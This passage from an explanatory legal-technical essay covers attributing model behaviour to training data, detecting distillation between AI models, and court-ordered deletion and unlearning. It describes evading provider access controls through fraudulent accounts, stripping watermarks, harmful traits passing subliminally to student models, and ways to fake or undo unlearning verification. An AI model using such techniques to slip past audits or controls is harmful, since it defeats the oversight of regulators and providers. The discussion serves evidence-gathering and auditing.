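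A regulator with full access, as the RealPage monitor may have, could answer the question more directly by retraining the model with and without the disputed data. Suppose five runs with rivals' leases give an average rent of $2,040, five without them give $2,010, and the standard deviation between runs is again $10. The $30 difference is nearly five times its standard error of $6.30, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard deviation were $40, the same difference across ten runs could easily be due to chance.

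Lee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a model that was learning arithmetic, with three runs for each type of data removed. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems after they removed random training text, and none after they removed the same amount of worked examples. When they removed ordinary web text instead, it solved 15 more than after random removal, but arithmetic then made up a larger share of the remaining data, which may explain the gain.

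The regulator therefore has to decide what would have replaced the disputed data. Without rivals' leases, RealPage might have trained on public asking rents or on fewer leases, which could give different rents. In a copyright case, the developer might have bought licences for the same books. The model would then have been identical, and the authors' loss would be the unpaid fee.

Attribution is more useful when nobody knows which data to suspect. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the fine-tuning text that taught a 7-billion-weight model about dangerous biology. When they retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, its loss on the biology test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. A regulator could similarly find the leases that most raise a city's rents, then confirm the result by retraining.

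*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving courts statistical evidence of attribution, like the estimates they already accept when apportioning antitrust damages. No court or agency is known to have relied on an influence score. Developers' own experiments may be used in court before influence scores are, because companies routinely train small models with and without a dataset to decide whether to use it. Vincent points to press coverage of such tests at Meta. A claimant who obtained the results in discovery would have a comparison that the developer had already paid for.

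## Detecting that a model was trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, a *student* model is trained on the outputs of a *teacher* model. An AI company that suspects a rival of distilling its model can't run retraining experiments, because the rival holds the training data. It can only search its own records of who queried its model and test the rival's model from outside.

The landlord who fitted a formula to the rival-lease program's prices copied the program exactly, since it consisted of two numbers. A language model trained on another model's outputs copies some traits better than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's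 confident style and little of its factual accuracy.

A model's writing style can be distinctive enough to identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time. A student model may also repeat its teacher's mistakes, or give the teacher's name when a user asks what it is. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, because good models should give the same correct answers anyway.

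### What the providers' logs show

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence of who sent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
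| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

None of the three had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the claims.

The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning, apparently to copy that ability in languages other than English. Google did not name a laboratory and attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives about DeepSeek. It claimed, as quoted by The News, that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had evaded its access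 restrictions and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

The logs are good evidence that somebody collected outputs on a large scale. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use.

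They are weaker evidence of who did it, because many people can use one account. According to Lawfare, students, professors and software developers also use the grey market that sells access to American models in China. One proxy network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic's metadata may well distinguish the distillation traffic from the other requests, but Anthropic did not publish it, so outsiders can't check.

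The logs also can't show what happened to the answers afterwards. A laboratory might train on all of them, train on the best tenth, or use them to compare Claude with its own model and then delete them. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing use in training. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and reports that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is strong circumstantial evidence that MiniMax wanted the answers for training, but it doesn't show which answers MiniMax trained on.

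Some uses of another model's outputs would leave few traces in the student. DeepSeek prompted Claude to grade answers, among other tasks. If a student trains on its own answers and Claude supplies only the scores, the training data contains no sentences written by Claude, so a test for Claude's wording would probably find nothing.

### Recognising the teacher from the student

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried to identify which "teacher" model's outputs a "student" model was trained on, using only the student's text. They trained small models on different teachers' outputs for tasks such as summarising and answering questions, then used a classifier to match each student to one of a fixed set of candidate teachers. Overlap in words and phrases was unreliable. Grammatical patterns, such as how often a model writes an article, an adjective and a noun in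 a row, worked better because students tended to reproduce their teacher's usual patterns.

The test's main weakness as court evidence is that the classifier must choose from a fixed set of possible teachers. Given five candidates, it will pick one even if the student learned from a sixth model or from none. To measure the false positive rate, an expert would have to add a "none of these" option and run the test on many models known to have had no teacher, which are increasingly hard to find.

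*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a known false positive rate. The tester measures how well the suspect model predicts each of the developer's training documents, then checks whether the results correlate with the order in which the developer used them. A model predicts its latest training text slightly better than its earliest, because the effect of training on a text fades as training continues. If the developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model would share that pattern only by chance.

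The researchers tried this on more than 40 models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, that others had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing a correlation that strong was about 1 in 100 million or less. But all these models started from the original's weights. A distilled student learns only from the original's outputs, so any trace of the order would probably be much fainter.

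The researchers' method for text could be more useful in a distillation case. They repeated the last phase of training, such as the final 1%, on reshuffled data, and could then tell from a few hundred tokens whether a text came from the original model. Repeating that 1% would cost about $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A provider could therefore apply the test to a rival's training file if a court made the rival hand it over. Another version of the method needs no retraining but requires several hundred thousand tokens.

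### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can prepare for a dispute by *watermarking* its model's outputs. In a common method, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the possible next tokens is favoured, and the model generates favoured tokens slightly more often. Text from elsewhere should contain about 50% favoured tokens. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens from a suspect model are favoured, that is 200 more than expected. The standard deviation is √10,000 / 2 = 50, so the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

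*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that students inherit this preference. The researchers had one model write watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned another on a mixture of these and ordinary text. Even when 5% of the training text was watermarked, a tester with the student's weights could detect the preference, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. Detection is harder for a tester who can see only the student's answers.

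The calculation assumes each token is a separate piece of evidence. If a text repeats the same phrase 50 times, one accidental match could count 50 times, so Sander and colleagues score repeated sequences only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later guarded further against false positives by ranking the true key against unused keys.

Watermarks are less reliable against a developer that expects them. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li, Liang and Hashimoto found that student models lost a learned watermark after fine-tuning on ordinary text. They also found that the watermarks that distort text least, which paying customers are least likely to notice, took the most examples to learn. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues completely removed inherited watermarks, either by rewording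 the training text in a targeted way or by cancelling the watermark's word preferences when the student generated text. The second method preserved what the student had learned. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on another model's outputs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through filtered data.

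The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The rent formula shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher and a student both start with a = 20 and b = 500, and someone raises the teacher's a to 21. The student then trains on a single example, the teacher's price of $521 for a cupboard of 1 square metre. The student's price is $520, so a small training step might raise both its weights by 0.1. That changes its price for a 70-square-metre flat from $1,900 to $1,907.10, closer to the teacher's $1,970, although the data included no flats. A student that started with a = 0 and b = 521 would already price the cupboard correctly, so training on that example would not change its prices for flats.

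Shared quirks of this kind could be evidence when a suspect model and its alleged teacher were both built from the same published weights. They are much less useful when two companies each trained a model from scratch. The experiment also means that a developer can't make a teacher's outputs harmless just by deleting every visible sign of an unwanted trait.

### The accusations of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between ways of reaching U.S. models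 and avoid detection. He did not explain how the government got this information. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the broader claim that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. The article names no models and describes no test.

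He may have meant statistical watermarks, such as SynthID, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. If he did, whoever holds the key could publish the number of tokens scored, the share favoured, and the scores of unrelated models on the same test without revealing the key. But he may have used the word loosely for models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, which would be much weaker evidence. Until someone publishes a test, a court should give the statement little weight.

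Moonshot had already responded to rumours. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said on 21 July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and denied that it was a distilled copy of an existing model. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Both statements could be true even if Moonshot fine-tuned K3 partly on Claude's answers. Using the answers to improve a model could be enough for the bills before Congress to apply.

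China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation too and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

More material followed in September, mostly about the collection of model outputs. CyberInsider reports that a joint advisory by three U.S. security agencies accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of campaigns involving millions of requests and billions of tokens since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies took this scale as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. This inference is reasonable for the campaigns as a whole, but it doesn't show what any particular model was trained on.

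Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and linked the largest to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, so someone has targeted models of the kind Kratsios named.

### Model output on the open web

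The main rival explanation is that the student model picked up the other model's outputs from the web. People post chatbot answers on forums, in code and in public datasets, and any developer that crawls those pages will train on them. DeepSeek gave this explanation for its own models in material published with *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It wrote that web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately included such text in general training.

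Training on web pages can explain most of the traces that outsiders notice. In an analysis discussed on Hacker News, K3 called itself Claude about 15% of the time and gave the exact identifier of a current Claude model. One anonymous commenter thought this pointed to records from Anthropic's paid service, and another thought it meant nothing. Public code that calls Claude also contains these identifiers, so the web is a plausible source. Suppose 60% of models deliberately distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, as do 30% of models trained only on recent web pages. A judge who starts with a 10% probability that a model was deliberately distilled should raise it to only about 18% after learning that the model sometimes calls itself Claude.

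If a provider watermarks everyone's answers with the same key, a student model with a genuine watermark may have picked it up from answers posted on the web. To rule this out, the provider could switch suspicious accounts to a separate key before banning them. A student that produces that key's tokens unusually often must have trained on answers sent to those accounts, either directly or through someone who passed them on.

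A provider that has kept its logs could also run the ranking test for planted markers using its own answers as the markers. Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the answer that Claude sent to a suspicious account was one of many it might have given. Anthropic could generate 99 new answers to the same prompt, with the same model version and settings, and use them as the secret alternatives. Over 10,000 prompts, a suspect model that never trained on the sent answers should rank them in the better half about 5,000 times, and 5,200 times would again be four standard deviations above chance.

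This test needs the suspect's token probabilities, which anyone with enough computing power can calculate for an open-weight model such as K3. Anthropic's February post reports no such test. The test would fail if the laboratory had reworded the answers or used only Claude's grades. It would also be impossible if the provider didn't keep the customer's text, and Anthropic's September report describes a platform that hid its requests by using a service that doesn't keep text.

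A positive result would make the open web an unlikely source, because few people would post thousands of answers to repetitive, machine-written prompts. It would not prove that the developer knew where the answers came from, since a contractor may have collected them and sold them as original work. Purchase records, messages between employees or the code that OpenAI attributes to DeepSeek's staff would be better evidence of what the developer knew. If a court ordered the developer to hand over the student model's training files, the provider could search them for the answers it sent, but an American court would have difficulty enforcing that order against a laboratory in Beijing.

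## Removing unlawful data and checking that it is gone

When a court or regulator finds that a developer trained a model on unlawful data, it can order the developer to delete the data, delete the model, retrain the model without the data, or alter the existing weights so that the model unlearns the data.

Suppose a company trained a rent model on 1 million leases, including 20,000 confidential leases from rivals.

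| Remedy | What the company keeps | Main cost | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the data | The model, with whatever it learned from the rivals' leases | Almost none | No copies of the files remain |
| Delete the model | The lawful leases | No service until a replacement is ready | No copies of the weights or models built from them remain |
| Retrain | The lawful leases and a new model | A new training run | The new run used neither the rivals' leases nor the old weights |
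| Unlearn | An altered version of the old model | Usually a small part of a training run | The rivals' leases no longer affect the model |

Deleting only the files makes sense when the wrong was possessing them, as with the pirated books in the *Bartz* settlement. RealPage, however, has to retrain its models, and European regulators may order a developer to erase a dataset or a model.

### The FTC's model deletion orders

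The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used model deletion more often than any other agency. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Wilf-Townsend traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The company had to destroy the data and any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from it.

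Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, trained face-recognition software on its users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any "Affected Work Product", which covers all models developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users.

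Everalbum could keep *face embeddings*, which are numerical descriptions of faces, for users who gave express consent within the 90 days. The order has no such exception for models, so Everalbum still had to delete models trained on the photos of users who later consented.

| Company | Models covered | Deadlines and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Developed in whole or in part with app users' biometric information | 90 days, unless the law requires the company to keep them |
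| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Developed in whole or in part with personal information from children who used a weight-loss app | 90 days |
| Ring (2023) | Developed in whole or in part from staff's review and labelling of customers' video recordings | No deletion if it is "technically infeasible" |
| Rite Aid (announced 2023, entered 2024) | Derived in whole or in part from customers' images in a face-recognition system | 45 days to delete the images, 60 days to instruct outside recipients to delete them |

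*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the WW order. The FTC says a federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022. The HIPAA Journal gives the deadlines for Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The FTC announced that Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete algorithms built from the images. Later orders against the software company Avast and three data brokers contain similar terms, the last two in January 2025.

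Ring's exception is odd, because any company can delete a file of weights. It probably matters only if the company has built the affected model into a larger system and can't separate the two.

Wilf-Townsend points out that Amazon's 2023 settlement over children's voice recordings, which some lists count as a model deletion order, let Amazon keep its existing models and only barred it from using deleted recordings to build or improve models in future. The FTC's *Amazon Proposed Stipulated Order* still has a useful definition of "data products", which includes services that the data "improved or enhanced" and so is broader than models trained on the data directly.

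Everalbum had to show compliance mainly through its own statements. It had to confirm each deletion in writing under penalty of perjury, file a detailed compliance report after a year, and produce records within ten days of a request. The FTC could interview willing staff. The order lasts 20 years. These terms make lying risky, but nobody outside the company had to confirm the deletion, and the company did not have to list the models or the locations of copies in its sworn statement.

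The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he left all options open. The same day he spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither payment nor deletion. OkCupid had given about 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014.

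Clarifai deleted the OkCupid users' photos even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told a congresswoman's office nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The company didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. The public has only the company's word that the models are gone.

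### When deletion goes too far

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's standard wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data condemns the whole model. He accepts that the rule was plausibly fair in the early cases, where specialised models seem to have got most of their value from the unlawful data. It fits large language models much less well. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If the works were unlawful data and the training had cost $100 million, their share of that cost by token count would be about $9.

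Token counts are a poor measure of value, since a developer may train on good text several times and junk only once. But even if Shakespeare's works were worth a thousand times their share of the tokens, destroying the model would cost far more than the developer gained from them. Wilf-Townsend argues that such destruction departs from traditional *disgorgement*, which takes from a wrongdoer only the profits that the wrong caused. He wants courts to weigh how culpable the developer was, the hardship to both sides and to third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. He also worries that private claimants could use the threat of deletion to turn small claims into cases that could ruin a company.

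No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote. A claimant seeking it under the U.S. Copyright Act would have to pass the usual test for an injunction, which includes showing that money would not be enough and that the order would be in the public interest.

His objection is convincing for a stray document, but a simple exemption for expensive models would be a mistake, because a developer that put a pirated library into a $100 million training run would be safer than one that put it into a $10,000 run. A court could instead vary the timing. If the rent company already plans to replace its model in nine months, the court could ban rivals' leases from the next version and make the company retire the old one on that date. This would cost the company little, but it would allow nine more months of recommendations based on rivals' rents. That delay might be tolerable for one novel in a language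 model, but it would be hard to defend for rents that are still current.

Deletion also achieves less as copies spread. The Everalbum order binds the company, its staff and anyone acting in concert with them who knows of the order. A customer who bought the model years earlier and fine-tuned it may fall outside that group. If the developer has published the weights, no order can recall them. Making the developer delete its own copy then punishes the developer but leaves the data in circulation.

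### The standard for unlearning

Unlearning is attractive because it would remove the data's effect without destroying the rest of the model. The usual standard is a model retrained from scratch without the data. Since training is partly random, retraining could produce any of many models, so the standard compares probabilities. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) sets out the strictest version, *exact unlearning*. For every set S of possible models,

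P(unlearned model is in S) = P(retrained model is in S)

*Approximate unlearning* allows a difference, which a common definition limits with two small numbers, ε and δ:

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, any test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most 1.1% of unlearned ones, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Such a test is nearly useless to someone looking for traces of the data. With ε = 5, the limit is 148%, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out. An expert who testifies that a method is "certified" should therefore have to give both ε and δ.

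### Exact unlearning by splitting the data

In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method of exact unlearning that takes less computation than full retraining. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

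If the rent company splits its 1 million leases into 20 shards of 50,000, removing one lease means retraining on 50,000 leases, or 5% of the work. The company can reduce this further by dividing each shard into ten slices. It trains on the first slice and saves the weights, then trains on the first two and saves the new weights, and so on up to all ten. If each stage takes time in proportion to its data, training on the whole shard takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. To remove a lease in the eighth slice, the company can start from the weights it saved after the seventh and redo only the last three stages, which take 8 + 9 + 10 = 27 units. That is about 2.5% of the work of training on all 20 shards.

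The saving shrinks quickly as deletions increase. Ten leases picked at random fall into about eight of the 20 shards, so without slicing, the company has to redo 40% of the work. If the 20,000 rivals' leases were scattered at random, every shard would contain about 1,000 of them, and sharding would save nothing. If the company had kept them together in one shard, it could remove them all by dropping that shard's model. A developer that doubts the legality of one source should give that source its own shard.

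In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, SISA removed items 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for a dataset of shopping records and 2.5 times as fast for photographs of house numbers. For ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost some accuracy. SISA trains each model on just a fraction of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model. The developer also has to choose SISA before training, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

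SISA has a legal advantage over methods that need less computation. After the company retrains the affected shard, no part of the system has been trained on the lease. An approximately unlearned model was still "developed in part" with the unlawful data, even if it perfectly imitates a retrained one, so it would apparently still fall under the wording of the Everalbum order. The U.S. Senate's pricing bill raises the same problem because it would ban algorithms that were "trained with" rivals' data.

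### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start with the finished weights and try to undo the data's effect, but they can leave some of it behind. In the one-weight rent program from the discussion of data attribution, the weight was 32 with a rival's lease and would have been 30 without it. The influence function estimated the lease's effect at 1.8, and subtracting that gives 30.2. The program then prices a 70-square-metre flat at $2,114 a month instead of $2,100, so the tenant pays $14 more because the lease's effect was not fully removed.

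A common way to remove unwanted text from a language model is to run training in reverse on it, so that each step makes the model less likely to produce it. Used alone, this soon ruins the model, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want the model to keep. Some methods offer mathematical guarantees, but *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that these rest on assumptions that usually don't hold for complex models.

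### How audits score removal

An audit has to measure what the model has lost and whether it still works. TOFU, a benchmark Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare it with one never trained on those authors. Because the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else.

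TOFU measures how strongly each model prefers true answers to false ones, then tests statistically whether the two models' preferences differ by more than chance would explain. A p-value above 0.05 usually counts as a pass. Maini and colleagues found no effective unlearning method among those they tried. Later in 2024, Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues reported reasonable results on TOFU even when removing half the data, while earlier methods struggled with 10%.

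A pass means only that the test found no difference, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to find one. With 1% of the authors there are 40 questions, and the two models' score distributions can differ by up to 30 percentage points at their widest gap and still pass. With 10% there are 400 questions and the limit is just under 10 points, so a developer that wants a pass would prefer the smaller test.

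MUSE, by Weijia Shi and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model has forgotten real news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can continue the text word for word or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference can detect that the text was in the training data. It also checks how well the model keeps its other abilities and holds up under large or repeated removals. On the news articles, the original model's continuations scored about 58 out of 100 for overlap with the real text, and those of a model retrained without the articles scored about 21. The target for removal is therefore about 21 rather than zero, because a model that never read an article will still guess some of its phrases. A score far below 21 reveals which articles someone tried to remove.

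Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced word-for-word copying and factual recall to some extent, but only one avoided severe leakage under membership inference. Plain reverse training reduced copying to zero, but the model lost useful knowledge too. OpenUnlearning, a 2025 project, brought together 13 methods and 16 measures from TOFU, MUSE and a third benchmark. It also tested the measures, because nobody had established which were reliable.

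Both benchmarks require a model retrained without the data. This makes them useful for comparing unlearning methods, but a company that has already retrained its real model this way has no need to unlearn. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* acknowledges that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited. In a real case, an expert can usually only show that the method worked on smaller models and run weaker tests on the actual one.

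### Why a model can pass and still keep the data

Many methods for removing information from a trained model only stop the model from outputting it. Further training can restore the information, sometimes even when the new text contains little of it. *Quantisation*, a routine form of compression that rounds the model's weights to save memory, can also restore it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested removal methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted information before compression to four bits per weight and 83% afterwards.

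Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning, because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and compression rounds both values to 0.5, the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests on compressed and further-trained versions of the model, particularly if customers will make such versions themselves.

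Here too, the auditor needs to compare the audited model with a similar one that never saw the removed fact. If the audited model relearns the fact in ten training steps, it may have kept a trace, or the fact may simply be easy to learn. Ten steps would be good evidence of a trace if the similar model needed 500, but not if it needed 12.

Weak tests also make removal look better than it is. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues found that the usual membership tests, which ignore how difficult each item is, overstated the protection unlearning gave. The same year, Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks and found information that unlearning had supposedly removed. A company will be tempted to tune its method until it passes a published test, so an inspector should keep some test questions secret.

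### Whether weights can prove removal

Thudi and colleagues' paper on training histories, discussed at the beginning, raised a more basic problem that better tests would not solve. If different datasets can produce the same weights, a developer could meet the usual definition of unlearning without changing the model, by pointing to a lawful dataset that would have produced it.

Suppose the one-weight rent program has a weight of 30 and trains on two 50-square-metre flats, the landlord's own at $1,500 and a rival's at $1,700. It predicts $1,500 for both, so the errors are 0 and $200. The size of the training step depends on the average of error × area, which is (0 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,000. Two of the landlord's own flats of the same size at $1,600 would have errors of $100 each and give the same average. The landlord could list those two in the training log instead, and the weight after this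 step would match the false log exactly.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a record of the training steps can't prove that a model has unlearned data, so a developer can only show that it ran a particular procedure designed for outsiders to inspect.

Some checks require data owners to put specially altered items into the data before training, ask for their removal, and then test whether the model still reacts to them. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that these checks cover only a small set of items chosen in advance, so a patient who posted on a forum in 2019 without adding such items could not use one. Other checks require the provider to prove that it ran the removal procedure. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted existing checks into two types and designed ways for a dishonest provider to pass both while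 its model kept the information.

How much these results matter depends on the inspector's access. An inspector with only the weights can't answer Thudi and colleagues' argument. One with the old training records can usually spot substituted batches, especially if the developer deposited a hash of its data and their order before training. If the inspector supervises a new training run, approves the data beforehand and sets their order, the developer can forge very little.

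Zhang and colleagues show that a company can cheat on unlearning verification, but they don't show that this is common, and a company that did it after an order like Everalbum's would be committing perjury. A company willing to do that could just as easily keep a copy of the old model, which no test of the new model would reveal. It could fake deletion in the same way, so fragile verification is a poor reason to prefer deletion to unlearning. The better reason is that unlearning often fails even when the company is honest.

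### Removing data and preventing outputs

An order may also require the wrong remedy. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other.

A filter that blocks a novel's text prevents one kind of output but doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't satisfy an order to remove the novel from the model. Removing the novel doesn't guarantee that the model stops producing details from it, either. The French novelist's invented village appears in reviews, so a chatbot retrained without her book may still name it. A model can also combine facts it learned separately. If a developer removes every post in which a patient mentions diabetes, the model may still infer the diagnosis from other posts about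 insulin and blood sugar.

The problem is worse for broad concepts. A developer can delete the files on a list, but nobody can list every image that helped a model learn what Spider-Man looks like, and a user could describe the costume without using the name. Bogen and colleagues also distinguish a model's outputs from what people do with them. No change to the weights could satisfy an order to prevent all harmful uses of a patient's data.

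The choice between ordering removal and ordering an output filter should depend on what the developer did wrong. If the wrong lies in how the developer got the data or in what the model contains, the court needs to order removal. If it lies in showing users copies of a protected work, a good filter on the developer's own service may be enough, and it costs far less than retraining. A filter would not work for a model whose weights have been published.

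### What an order should specify

The FTC's orders specify deadlines and sworn statements but leave most of the technical questions open. For the rent company, an order that an inspector could check would cover at least these points:

1. **Which data.** The order should identify the 20,000 leases by file hash, source and date, and cover reformatted copies and near-duplicates.
2. **Which models.** It should cover every model trained on the leases at any stage, every model fine-tuned or distilled from one of those, and any product that they improved. The company should list them all, with the location of each copy.
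3. **What counts as compliance.** If the company has to retrain, it should start from random weights and use no outputs of the old model. If it may unlearn, the order should state how close the result must come to a retrained model and how the company will show this.
4. **Records of the new run.** The company should lodge hashes of the data, their order and the code with an outsider before training starts, and save checkpoints.
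5. **Tests.** The inspector should choose the items and keep them secret until the company has submitted its final weights, then test compressed and further-trained versions as well. The order should set the pass mark. To show with 95% confidence that an attack recovers fewer than 1 in 1,000 removed items, for example, the inspector needs about 3,000 random attempts without a success.
6. **The model in use.** The inspector should be able to compare the hash of the weights on the company's servers with the hash of the weights that passed, at any time and without notice.
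7. **Other holders.** The company should notify every customer and contractor who received the data, the weights or a derived model, and report who confirmed deletion and who didn't reply.
8. **Dates and signatures.** There should be separate deadlines for stopping use, deleting and reporting. A named officer with access to the records should sign the list of destroyed models under penalty of perjury.

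The order of these steps matters because a company that destroys everything on the first day also destroys the evidence. An inspector needs the old weights to tell whether the new model was fine-tuned from them, and the leases to test whether the new model still reproduces them. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, but did not require anyone to keep material for checking the deletion. A court could order an independent custodian to keep one sealed copy of the leases and the old weights, give only the inspector access to it, and destroy it once the inspector has finished.
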